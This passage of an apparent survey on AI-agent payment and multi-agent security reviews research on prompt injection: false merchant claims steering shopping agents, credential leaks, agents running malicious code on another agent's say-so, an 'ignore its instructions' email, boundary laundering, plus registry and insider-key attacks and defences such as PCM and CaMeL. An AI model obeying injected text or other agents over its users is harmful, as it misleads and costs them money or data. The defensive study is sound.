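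The cart attack leaves evidence in the signed record. The merchant's signature is valid, but the cart differs from what the merchant displayed, which a program can detect by comparing the two.

### A false claim and a consistent cart

The attack on the choice of product matters most because it leaves no such evidence. Suppose a user asks for wireless headphones, and a merchant lists one suitable pair at $60 and another at $90. The description of the $90 pair falsely claims that the $60 pair has been discontinued and replaced by this one. Because of this claim, the agent puts the $90 pair in the cart.

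Every check on the cart now passes. The merchant displayed these headphones, the price matches the listing, the total is right and the money goes to the correct merchant. The false claim affected the decision, but it contradicts nothing in the cart. Like the corrupted handoffs in *Signed but Not Safe*, the cart was wrong before anyone signed it. Also signing the product description would give the user evidence for a later dispute, but the signature would still verify because the merchant wrote the description.

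The claim is also harder for a model to reject. The other two attacks contain instructions, and developers can train a model to ignore instructions in product descriptions. But a shopping agent needs to know what is in stock, and often only the merchant can tell it, so an agent that ignored everything merchants said wouldn't be much use.

Louck and colleagues found some evidence that false claims sway models more often than instructions do. Claude-sonnet-4.6 followed an instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 trials, but acted on a false claim in 9 of 32. The two sets of trials used different scenarios, so the comparison is only approximate. Across 27 models from six organisations, false claims meant to steer the choice of product succeeded in 71.8% of trials. When a false claim instead supported an inflated price, an extra item or a different payee, nearly every model carried the change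 into the cart.

A user who is present can still refuse the $90 headphones, since the 73.3% measures recommendations, not completed payments. However, a screen that shows only the finished cart gives the user no reason to refuse, because it doesn't show that the $60 pair was available.

### Seventeen Google models and two from outside

The attack on product choice worked on all seventeen Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, with success rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. Larger models were not reliably safer. Gemini-2.5-pro recommended the more expensive product in 61.9% of trials, and gemini-3.1-pro-preview in 67.1%. An early result wrongly suggested that gemini-2.5-pro resisted completely, because a limit on reply length had cut off its answers before the product's name and the scoring counted them as refusals.

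Louck and colleagues also tested two models from other companies. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 failed in 41.1% of trials and Anthropic's claude-opus-5 in 1.2%. The latter either declined to recommend the unfamiliar premium brand, checked availability with the merchant, or suggested a third product. Checking is a good response because it takes the claim into account without assuming it is true.

The 1.2% result suggests that developers can train models to resist this attack, but one resistant model doesn't help much in predicting which others would resist it. Louck and colleagues argue that buyers can't judge a model's resistance by its vendor, price or general capability. Their credential tests support this. One of Google's open models leaked credentials in 5% of trials, while gemini-3.1-flash-lite, also from Google, leaked them in 95%, though each model had only 20 trials. The organisation that maintains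 a payment protocol doesn't choose its partners' models, but an operator who does choose the model could reduce the risk considerably by testing for this attack and retesting after each update.

The weakness isn't specific to AP2. On two unrelated agent frameworks, false claims changed the agent's choice in 30 of 30 and 29 of 30 trials, and the choice never changed without them. Google's own consumer assistant rejected a false claim in all eight trials when the user pasted it into the chat, but followed the same wording in 12 of 12 trials when it fetched the claim from a web page. These samples are small, but the difference suggests that the product's filter protected the chat and not the retrieved pages, where a merchant's text would normally appear.

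### Binding the lookup and the cart

Louck and colleagues built a defence called A-VIP, which checks the agent's actions against what the user authorised and what the merchant displayed. It mostly ignores the wording of product descriptions.

To look up credentials, the agent now sends a session identifier instead of an email address, and the wallet works out which user is logged in. The wallet then returns a single-use token tied to that session, a hash of the cart, one merchant and an expiry time. The agent can't ask for another user's payment methods because the request has no field for specifying a user. A model checker, a program that explores every state of a small formal model, confirmed these properties for three users, two sessions and three merchants. The check assumed that the cryptography was secure.

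For the cart, the agent's software saves a copy of each listing when it displays the products. Conventional code later accepts a signed cart only if:

- each item appears in the saved listing at the same price;
- the quantity is no more than the user requested;
- the currency matches;
- the total equals the sum of the items;
- the money goes to the merchant that displayed the product.

Taxes and shipping can appear as separate lines if the merchant displayed them or the user authorised them. These rules, together with checks against reused mandates, rejected all seven types of cart corruption in the tests.

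Louck and colleagues report no false positives for either kind of binding. The cart result rests mainly on the logic of the rules and on 68 internally consistent carts, not on traffic from real shops. If a shop legitimately raised a price after displaying it, the rules would reject the cart, and the agent would have to display the new price and save it. The saved listing must also come from code that the language model can't influence. Louck and colleagues assume the shopping agent is honest, whereas AP2's security document treats it as a potential attacker.

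A-VIP also has a scanner that looks for suspicious text, but its designers treat it as secondary. It raised false alarms on 12% of a deliberately varied set of 50 harmless texts, and language models that had access to its verdicts often got past it by rewording the attacks.

### Where the defence can only ask the user

The cart checks accepted all 68 carts produced by successful attacks on the choice of product. This was the correct result for those checks, because the carts matched the listings. A-VIP therefore also requires the agent to ask the user for confirmation if the user has set no budget and the cart costs more than the cheapest product that meets the request.

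In the headphones example, the user would learn that a $60 pair also fits the request. The rule triggered a confirmation prompt for each of the 68 carts. It also triggered one for each of the 16 harmless requests in which the more expensive product was the right one and the user had given no budget, but for none of the eight similar requests with a budget.

Louck and colleagues conclude that a budget removes the needless questions without weakening the protection. This doesn't seem to follow from the rule as they describe it. If the user sets a budget of $100, the $90 headphones fall within it, so the agent doesn't have to ask, and the false claim succeeds. A budget lets the agent spend up to that amount, but the user may still prefer to spend less.

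The rule also can't detect a worse product at the same or a lower price, and it only helps if the user reads the question. Like the IsolateGPT and keystore experiments, the tests measured how often the system asked but not how people answered.

### How far constraints answer the attacks

AP2 relies on constraints to limit the damage, but its sample code doesn't always set them. The sample shopping agent for absent users sets a list of allowed payees and a range for the amount. The one for users who are present leaves the constraints empty, so the verifying code finds no violations. Louck and colleagues ran their main tests on this second agent.

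Leaving them empty fits AP2's design, in which a user who is present approves the exact checkout instead of setting constraints in advance. But the limits in the security document then don't protect these users, who must rely on their own judgement of the cart. That judgement is little help if the cart looks normal.

To find out what constraints would have prevented, Louck and colleagues applied the checks used by the first agent to recorded attack results from 27 models:

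| What the false claim achieved | Cases | Effect of the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the attacker | 634 | The list of allowed payees rejected all of them |
| Inflated price | 534 | A maximum equal to the requested price rejected all of them |
| Extra item, with no change in the total | 597 | The maximum rejected none of them |
| More expensive product | 567 | A tight maximum rejected all of them, but a generous one would not |

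AP2's constraints are thus effective against two of these outcomes. A-VIP's comparison with the listing deals with the extra items. Whether AP2 blocks the more expensive products depends on how precisely the user can state a maximum in advance. A limit of $60 would block the $90 headphones, but a user who doesn't yet know what headphones cost might reasonably choose $100. The loss would still be limited, as AP2 promises, but the user would pay $30 more than necessary. These results come from applying the rules to recorded outcomes, so they don't show how the agent for absent users would behave under a live attack.

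### When the attacker influences the constraints

The language model usually drafts the constraints from the user's request, so an attacker may be able to corrupt them too. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, demonstrated this as part of a wider analysis of version 0.2. In their example, the user is absent when the purchase takes place, and the agent consists of several smaller agents:

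1. The user asks for one camera costing no more than $50.
2. A recent change to a prompt has loosened the rules of the sub-agent that compares draft mandates with the user's request.
3. The merchant claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its pricing tool returns that range without naming a payee.
4. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no limit on who can receive the money.
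5. The trusted surface presents the higher maximum as room for checkout costs, and the user approves it.
6. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and the payment passes every check.

The constraint worked correctly here, but it enforced the wrong number. Aviv and colleagues recommend that conventional code reject any maximum above the user's stated limit, and that the trusted surface display the exact maximum and a clear notice when the payee is unrestricted. These measures are sensible, but the code needs a reliable record of the original $50, because the comparison is useless if a misled model supplies that number.

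Their full catalogue contains 48 threats, of which eight received a High severity score in at least one arrangement of agents and tools:

| Family | What the attack corrupts | Threats | Rated High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | The information from which an agent forms a mandate | 10 | 2 |
| Authority spoofing | The link between a signature and the party responsible | 9 | 1 |
| Supply chain and trust roots | The software, registries and identities that participants rely on | 13 | 3 |
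| State binding | The link between what the user authorised and what the system does | 9 | 1 |
| Accountability | The records of who did what | 7 | 1 |

Eight independent raters reached the same severity level as the original rater in 111 of 120 ratings. This agreement shows that people can apply the scoring method consistently, but not that the scores predict how often the attacks will occur. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public AP2 deployment existed. Their five demonstrations cover all eight High threats and show that the attacks are possible under the stated conditions. The camera example requires a careless prompt change, a dishonest merchant and a user who accepts the explanation, and nobody has measured how often these three conditions occur together.

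Better use of signatures would fix some of the other problems. In AP2's sample code, the shopping agent can attach unsigned fraud-risk data to a payment, and the wallet and payment processor may rely on it when deciding whether to ask for further proof of identity. A fraudster who runs the shopping agent can report a low risk. Aviv and colleagues propose that the wallet and processor accept risk data only from an authorised source, such as the trusted surface. Having the agent sign the data wouldn't help, since the fraudster controls the agent.

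## Tests in which the sender or the signing authority is dishonest

AP2's mandates record what a user authorised, but a payment agent can't use them to check whether another agent's account of events is true. The payment agent can't safely leave that judgement to its language model, because models often do what another agent asks, even when they would refuse the same request from a document or a person.

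### How readily models obey another agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether 18 language models would run malicious software on the computer they were working on. The instruction came from one of three places:

| Source of the instruction | Models that complied at least once |
|---|---|
| The user's prompt | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| A document that the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
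| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Three models refused the instruction when it was in a document but complied when another agent passed it on. One of the three also refused it when it came from the user. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

These percentages are the share of models that complied at least once in up to 18 trials per source. A model that complied one time in ten would have about an 85% chance of being counted as vulnerable over 18 trials. The results therefore show that nearly every model can fail, but not how often. The agents also had short, general system prompts with no special defences.

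The comparison between documents and agents is also imperfect because the agent's job differed between the tests. The agent was answering a user's question in the document test, but in the agent test its only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions, which may explain some of the extra obedience. The result is still relevant to isolated modules because many tool runners have this same job.

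*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) reports attack success rates for whole systems built on three popular frameworks. A malicious web page got these systems to run harmful code 45% to 64% of the time, averaged across models, and every time for some combinations of model and orchestrator. Older prompt-injection attacks almost never worked on the same systems. In several cases the system ran harmful code even though one of its agents had refused to help.

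Triedman and colleagues explain this as a confused deputy problem. The system trusts each agent to report correctly on its own task, so an outsider's text can come back as a trusted agent's report.

Some evidence suggests that models don't always trust other agents more than humans. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) had models play games in which one player decides how much money to send to another, and most models sent more to humans than to other agents. This doesn't contradict the other results, because generosity in a game differs from obeying an instruction. All three works used models from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer models may refuse more often.

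### Records that the sender can't write

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), has conventional code check the sender's claims before the receiving model reads them. In the full version of the refund example, A claims that Alice approved the refund, that the refund software passed its tests, and that A fetched the order from the shop's server.

PCM relies for evidence on a log that the attesting signer keeps and A can't write to. The signer records each tool call A makes and marks who reported the result. If A ran the tool itself, the signer has only A's report of the result. If a separate program called an executor ran it, the executor reports the result directly to the signer. The log also contains people's answers to approval requests and reports from network monitors.

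B needs to verify a few records without downloading the whole log. The signer therefore arranges the log as a Merkle tree. It hashes every record, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. The signer signs the root and the number of records. To show that a record is in the log, A sends the record along with the other hashes that B needs to recompute the root. For a log of n records, this takes at most

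⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes,

so a log of nine records needs up to four and a log of a million needs up to 20. If A changes anything in the record, B computes a different root and the evidence fails.

B's code then gives each claim one of three results:

- **Proven** means that the evidence verifies, and that someone other than A recorded what the claim states.
- **Unproven** means that there is no evidence, that only A reported the event, or that the record shows less than the claim. For example, an attempt to connect to a server doesn't prove that A reached it.
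- **Failed** means that the claim is malformed, that its evidence doesn't verify, or that no record supports it.

B rejects the message if any claim fails. If no claim fails but at least one is unproven, B accepts the message only as A's word. That way, B doesn't treat an honest agent that lacks evidence as a liar.

### The refund request with its evidence

Alice's approval is harder to check than it looks, because A chooses the names of its own tool calls. A could ask to read a harmless file, name that call "refund-81-approved", and get Alice to approve it. An early draft of PCM would have accepted that approval as proof. The current version requires three linked records: the signer's decision that A's call needed approval, the signer's request to Alice, and her answer.

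Alice's approval also has to cover the request that B received. It does if it created the grant attached to the message, or if Alice approved the same action with exactly the same details. The log stores only a keyed hash of each call's details, so A can reveal the details of one call to B without exposing the rest.

Ghosh's demonstration runs several versions of the request:

| What A tries | Result |
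|---|---|
| A $120 refund, with evidence of Alice's approval | B accepts |
| The same request, plus an unsupported claim that the tests passed | B accepts it as unproven |
| An approval claim with one altered hash in its evidence | B rejects |
| A $500 refund, with evidence of Alice's approval | B rejects, because the grant stops at $200 |
| Asking the signer to sign a message as B | The signer refuses |

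A proof of the claim about tests shows that an executor ran one exact command and that the command reported success. PCM rejects commands that would report success whether or not the tests passed. It can't check whether the tests were any good, so B has to compare the command with a list of test suites that B accepts.

### Approval chains that can only narrow

Alice's grant in the example doesn't let A pass its permission on. Suppose instead that she allows this, and that A wants a second agent, D, to handle the refund. A asks the signer for a new grant in D's name. The signer compares it with Alice's, which allows up to $200 on order 81 for one hour:

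| Grant that A requests for D | Signer's response |
|---|---|
| Up to $150 on order 81, for 30 minutes | Signs it |
| Up to $250 on order 81, for 30 minutes | Refuses, because the amount is higher |
| Up to $150 on any order, for 30 minutes | Refuses, because the order limit is missing |
| Up to $150 on order 81, for two hours | Refuses, because it outlasts Alice's grant |

Write C₀ for the conditions in Alice's grant, C₁ for those in the next grant, and so on, and S(C) for the set of requests that satisfy the conditions C. The rule then guarantees

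S(Cₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ S(C₁) ⊆ S(C₀),

so no agent in the chain can make a request that Alice's grant would not have allowed. B checks the whole chain again when the message arrives. This second check matters if the signer has a bug. Ghosh tested it with 11 invalid grants that carried genuine signatures, and the verifier rejected all of them.

The comparison uses a fixed table of rules instead of general logic. If Alice's grant is for "exactly order 81", a new grant for "at least 81 and at most 81" fails, even though it means the same thing. The table is inflexible, but it makes different verifiers more likely to reach the same result.

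Every chain has to start with a person's approval. That person can't approve a grant for their own agent, and the first grant can last at most 24 hours. PCM has no way to revoke a grant, but the operator can put A on hold, and the signer will then stop signing A's messages.

Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, proposes a simpler chain that records delegation without enforcing limits. A token starts with a person's signed authorisation, which includes a plain-language statement of the task. Each agent then adds an entry that describes what it is doing. The signature on entry k covers

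(root signature, entry 1, …, entry k − 1, entry k),

so anyone who changes an earlier entry invalidates every signature from that point on. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the chain offline.

This protects the text of the entries but not their accuracy. Dalugoda acknowledges that a hijacked agent can add a genuine entry that misdescribes its action. D could write "checking refund status" while paying out the money. The first version also uses the issuer's key for every entry, so the signature doesn't show which agent wrote the entry. It also appears that someone could delete the last entry and leave a shorter chain that still verifies. The chain is useful for investigating a payment afterward, but B would need separate limits to stop it.

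### The benchmark of 926 messages

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, 712 of them false. He ran real test suites, web requests, file writes and approvals, and labelled each message according to what had happened. The false messages covered 16 kinds of lie, such as invented events, altered records, replayed messages and widened grants. The other 214 included 83 ordinary honest messages, along with true claims that lacked good evidence or used unusual formats.

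PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10, an acceptance rate of 1.4% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 2.6%). That rate applies only if B doesn't act on unproven claims. If B treated them as true, it would act on 86 false messages, or about 12%. The benchmark doesn't test whether a language model would avoid acting on claims labeled "unproven".

PCM missed two of the four targets Ghosh had set before the first run. One was to accept no lies. The other was to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had good evidence, and PCM proved 76 of 78. The two unproved claims were about requests to a web server that replied "not found". A had reached the server, but the executor recorded the reply as a failure. PCM met the other two targets. It never treated an agent's own report as proof, and two separately written verifiers agreed on all 926 messages.

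For comparison, Ghosh modelled what a receiver could check under six deployed protocols:

| What the receiver uses | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 (100%) |
| A2A with a signed agent card | 712 (100%) |
| uAgents, which signs messages and names the receiver | 702 (98.6%) |
| Signed web requests with replay checks | 682 (95.8%) |
| SCITT receipts, which show that a record is in a log | 550 (77.2%) |
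| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | 509 (71.5%) |
| AP2 | 504 (70.8%) |
| AP2, SCITT and signed web requests together | 365 (51.3%) |
| PCM | 10 (1.4%) |

The first four rows are strong evidence that verifying the sender gives little protection against a sender who lies. SCITT catches many forged records, but it has no rule for deciding whether a genuine record supports the claim it is attached to. An agent can therefore attach a real record of a failed test and say that the test passed.

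The table is less fair to AP2 and Verifiable Intent, which exist to authorise purchases. Of the 712 lies, 450 were about tests, servers or files, and both protocols accepted all of those because they don't cover such claims. AP2 caught 208 of the other 262, which were about approvals and grants. Ghosh notes that AP2 caught some of these only because the test data lacked details that a real mandate would contain, and estimates that a faithful count would be 553 accepted lies instead of 504.

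Ghosh built PCM, the benchmark and the six models of rival protocols. He added the models after seeing PCM's results, and based them on the published specifications rather than running the protocols' own software. He also used the benchmark to improve PCM. In the first version of the test, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Six cited an approval for a smaller or different action, such as a $5 approval used to support a $50 refund, and seven exploited an ambiguous way of writing network addresses. He fixed both faults, added 47 messages and ran the test again. The 1.4% therefore comes from lies that PCM's designer had already studied, and an outside team might well find others that PCM accepts.

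The benchmark also ran the signer and the executor in the same process on one machine, so it tests the checking rules but not how well a real deployment would isolate the signer from a hijacked agent.

PCM adds modest overhead. A message with one claim is typically 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, about 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof. A message with three claims is about 11.7 kilobytes. The median verification time was 0.8 milliseconds for one verifier and 1.2 for the other. The sender also waits about a second for the signer to publish a signed root that covers the newest records. The receiving model doesn't have to read the evidence, so the extra size doesn't take up space in its input.

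### Old evidence and harmful requests within the grant

All ten accepted lies used evidence that had once been accurate. In five of them, a test suite passed, someone changed the code, the suite failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender wrote a file twice and cited the first version. PCM proves that an event happened, but the sender chooses which records to attach and can leave out later ones.

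B can reduce this problem by refusing old evidence. Ghosh recommends judging its age by the oldest record attached, because a dishonest sender can always add a newer one. If B knows when the code last changed, it can also refuse any test result from before then. For files, B can compare the contents it holds with the hash in the claim, the only one of these checks that fully rules out a later change.

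Ghosh has also designed a stronger remedy for a later version. The signer would add the position of A's latest record to each message, and A would have to attach every record from the cited event up to that point. A could no longer hide the failed test. Each attached record would add about one kilobyte, so the remedy would suit short tasks better than long ones.

Fresh evidence would still not stop a harmful request that the grant allows. If the customer is owed $120 and a hijacked A asks for $200, the request is within Alice's limit and passes every check. Ghosh says that PCM doesn't make a compromised agent honest and that the grant sets the limit on the damage. B's operator therefore needs narrow grants as well as good evidence. Alice could have approved exactly $120 instead of a maximum of $200.

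### A dishonest registry

PCM's guarantees all assume an honest signer, just as SAGA's assume an honest Provider, its central registry. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, tested what happens when the Provider is dishonest. They ran 16 attacks, and each began in the Provider's database, its access checks or the program that handles requests:

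| What the dishonest Provider does | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Keeps a legitimate user out | 2 |
| Registers a user without verifying that a real person is behind the account | 1 |
| Leaks users' personal data | 2 |
| Ignores or alters an owner's changes to an agent | 2 |
| Lets agents make contact against an owner's policy | 4 |
| Blocks contact that the policy allows | 5 |

Suppose A's owner discovers that A has been hijacked and tells the Provider to revoke it. A dishonest Provider can confirm the revocation without carrying it out and keep giving A one-time keys for contacting B. The owner believes A is harmless, and B sees nothing unusual. Registering users without verifying them makes this worse, because investigators may be unable to trace an agent to a person.

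Running several copies of the Provider doesn't necessarily help, because ordinary replication protects against copies that crash but not copies that send false information. Laws and colleagues therefore propose four remedies.

**Byzantine replication** requires the copies to agree on each operation through a protocol that tolerates lying. This takes 3f + 1 copies to tolerate f dishonest ones, as in the Byzantine generals problem without signatures. It can prevent both wrong decisions and blocked requests, but each operation requires many more messages between the copies. It can't stop a dishonest copy from leaking the data it stores.

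A separate program, the monitor, compares the requests and replies with the changes in the database. If an owner revokes A and the database doesn't change within a short time, the monitor reports a fault. In tests with a 100-millisecond limit, it detected every injected attack. This remedy works only if the traffic records, the view of the database and the monitor itself are trustworthy.

Users can audit the Provider by sending it test requests to which they know the right answers. For example, an auditor registers two agents that aren't allowed to contact each other and then checks whether the Provider lets them. Like replication, auditing doesn't detect leaks of private data.

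In a hybrid design, the operator divides the agents into groups and uses Byzantine replication only for the most sensitive groups. The others can use monitoring or auditing.

| Version of SAGA | Requests handled, compared with ordinary SAGA | Provider's share of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0.32 s |
| Byzantine replication | About 1% | 2.45 s |
| Monitoring | About 95% | Under 0.34 s |
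| Auditing | About 85% | Under 0.34 s |
| Hybrid, with one group in ten replicated | Varies with the mix | 0.63 s on average |

Byzantine replication appears to reduce throughput sharply (first column) but add fairly little delay (second column). The language models in the three test tasks took between 8 and 34 seconds, so another two seconds is tolerable for an agent that handles payments. The lost capacity is a bigger problem for a Provider that serves many agents. The real overhead may also be higher, because the throughput tests replicated only the database and not the program that makes the access decisions.

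Agents in the replicated group still wait about as long as they would under full replication, which the hybrid's average doesn't show. That delay seems acceptable for payment agents, while the agents that look up opening hours can use the faster groups.

### How long an audit takes to find an attack

Laws and colleagues derive a formula for how quickly auditing works. Suppose an auditor makes m checks every δ seconds. The Provider cheats on each request with probability α, and a check detects cheating with probability q. The expected time until the first detection is

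δ / (1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ).

With four checks every 15 seconds and perfect detection (q = 1), this gives:

| Share of requests on which the Provider cheats | Expected time to detection |
|---|---|
| 30% | 20 seconds |
| 1% | 6.3 minutes |
| 0.1% | 63 minutes |

The formula assumes that the Provider can't tell auditors from other users and cheats both at the same rate. Laws and colleagues warn that a Provider that recognises auditors can behave well towards them, so they advise auditors to imitate normal users closely.

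A Provider that wants to attack one company doesn't need to recognise the auditors. If it follows the rules for everyone except the owner of B, audits by other users won't find anything. The experiments don't cover this case, because their simulated attacker cheated users indiscriminately. B's owner could still detect the attack by auditing B's policy. Monitoring is better suited to targeted attacks because it examines every request instead of a sample.

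All four remedies also depend on who runs the computers. Byzantine replication with four copies tolerates one dishonest copy. If one company runs all four copies, a single administrator may be able to change every one, and agreement between the copies is then weak evidence that they are honest. Laws and colleagues cite insider threats as a reason to protect the Provider, so an operator who shares this concern should have different organisations, or at least different administrators, run the copies.

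### An insider with a valid signing key

An insider who holds a genuine key can pass all of these checks. In PCM, the same key signs messages, grants and the roots of the log. Ghosh explains that whoever holds it can sign messages as any agent, issue grants in any person's name and create false records to support them. An employee with the key could sign a $9,000 refund request as A, attach a grant in Alice's name and add records of an approval she never gave, and B would accept all of it.

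The verifier in Ghosh's benchmark rejected the 11 badly formed grants because they broke the rules for a valid chain. An insider would write a new grant that follows those rules, and neither the benchmark nor the SAGA experiments tested this. Dalugoda excludes attackers who have the issuer's key and treats key theft as an operational security issue, outside the protocol.

PCM has a partial defence in witnesses, which are outside services that also sign the root of the log. A witness signs a new root only if the new log extends the one it saw before. If the insider has copied the key but doesn't control the signer, any log they publish with false records will conflict with the next version the honest signer publishes, and the conflict exposes the forgery. If the insider controls the signer, there is only one history. The insider can add a false approval as the next record, and the witnesses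 will sign the new root because they check whether the log is consistent, not whether its records are true. Witnesses also don't sign messages or grants, so a forged grant can succeed wherever B doesn't ask for log evidence.

An insider could also act through an executor. B trusts an executor's report that the tests passed and uses the tool's name to decide what kind of action took place. An executor that records a web request under the name of a command-line tool could make a successful download look like a successful test. Ghosh's specification forbids this mislabeling, but B can't detect it from the message.

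Separating duties can make an insider's job harder. Goujon proposes using different components to suggest an action, decide whether to allow it, issue the permission and verify it before execution. In his design, only the deciding component could widen the permissions by itself, provided that the others give it accurate information. This narrows the search for a culprit but leaves one component that everyone has to trust. Goujon presents the idea as an untested argument.

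Requiring two people is a more direct protection. PCM already stops people from approving requests from their own agents, so a dishonest employee needs a colleague's approval. Dalugoda's tokens can record joint approval, with a second person's token linked to the first. This protects against one dishonest approver only if the two tokens need different signing keys, because an insider with a key that signs both can supply both approvals.

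Once an operator discovers that a key has leaked, receivers can stop trusting it, and every message signed with it then fails verification. Honest agents have to send their requests again under a new key. Ghosh advises receivers to treat everything they accepted since the leak as unverified, but this doesn't recover money B has already paid. For large refunds, B's operator could set a maximum in B's code that no signed message can raise, or have B contact Alice through a channel that doesn't depend on the signer.

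## Tests of limits on what a hijacked module can do

A maximum amount set in B's code holds even when the sender is hijacked and every signature is valid. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent extend this kind of limit to everything an agent does. A hostile document may still mislead the language model in these systems, but conventional code limits what the model's output can cause. They decide most cases by rule, whereas IsolateGPT asked the user about doubtful requests.

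### An email task in CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It develops Simon Willison's 2023 idea of dividing the work between two language models. The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the data the tools return. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that data.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give an example of the kind of task that needs this protection. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. One email tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. An ordinary agent might obey, but CaMeL would work through the task like this:

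1. The planning model writes a short program from the user's request alone. The program fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends the summary to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional code, runs the program. It fetches the emails, hides them from the planning model and records where they came from.
3. The quarantined model reads the emails, including the hostile one, and returns a summary. The interpreter records that the summary depends on the emails.
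4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the operator's policies, which are rules about where each value came from and who may read it. A policy might require that the manager be allowed to read the emails behind the summary.
5. If the policies allow it, the interpreter sends the message.

The program has no step that sends mail to a stranger, so the hostile email can't make it send any. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new branch. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. The hostile email can still corrupt the summary, for example by getting the quarantined model to include private details that the manager shouldn't see. The policies in step 4 are meant to catch such cases.

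### CaMeL with its policies on and off

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday tasks, and kept task performance comparable. A later rerun was less favourable. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each task and three repetitions. The attack counts below cover only the runs that finished:

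| Model | Policies | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Separating the two models stopped almost every attack by itself. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the program for the user's task would never call. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. On these figures, the policies don't seem worth that loss, although AgentDojo's attacks were designed for ordinary agents and not to exploit the gaps that CaMeL's policies close.

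Two of the five successful attacks show why the policies can matter. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever controlled the file could choose any tool.

The table doesn't include an undefended agent, because CaMeL separates the two models even with its policies off. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured undefended agents on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share each task. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of trials without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent ran CaMeL with no policies. The undefended agents completed 71.7% of harmless tasks. CaMeL lowered this completion rate substantially, though less for the strongest models. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it cut completion by 21.6 percentage points on average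 and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

Most of these failures happened because CaMeL commits to a program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can call another tool when the need arises, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planning model already wrote that call into the program.

AgentDojo's original attacks are also becoming less informative. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them in the multi-agent test without any defence. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model resisted every original case the researchers selected, so they generated new ones. The new attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence, 2.5% with CaMeL and 7.5% with PromptArmor, a competing defence. CaMeL scored only 27.5% on task completion, while PromptArmor scored 90%. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, so the test may have had as few as 40 cases.

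### Labels lost between agents

CaMeL's protection can disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, and planted a hostile instruction in the database.

The database agent and the orchestrator followed their programs correctly, but the orchestrator's program put the summary into a message that began "Send this summary to Julie via Slack". The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the hostile text in the summary and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. A signature on the message would have verified, because the orchestrator did send it.

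Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to the next. It accounted for every attack that still succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents lacks control-flow integrity as a whole if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into two parts. One is an instruction that can't depend on any tool's output, and it is the only part the receiving agent's planning model reads. The other carries everything else as named values, which keep the record of their origin. With this change, no attack succeeded in 949 trials on each of the five models. It lowered task completion on the maintenance benchmark by another 3.2 points on average. The guarantee covers agents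 arranged in a tree, where each takes instructions from one parent, and they leave agents that message one another as equals to future work.

The record of origins can also be wrong within a single agent. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influences. Suppose a variable starts as "rich", and the program changes it only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the branch that changes the variable never runs, so the interpreter doesn't mark the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. Multi-CaMeL inherits this fault. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language with machine-checked proofs that its interpreter tracks such influences.

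### FIDES

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, designed FIDES around explicit labels. Every value has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. When the system combines values, the result is untrusted if any of them was, and only people who could read all of them may read it. For two documents with different readers, this gives

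{Ann, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dan} = {Ben, Carla}.

Two basic policies use these labels. One lets the system take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted information alone led to it. The other lets the system send information only to people permitted to read it. Operators can apply either policy on its own or relax it for a particular field. For instance, they might require that a trusted source specify a message's recipient but allow untrusted text in the body.

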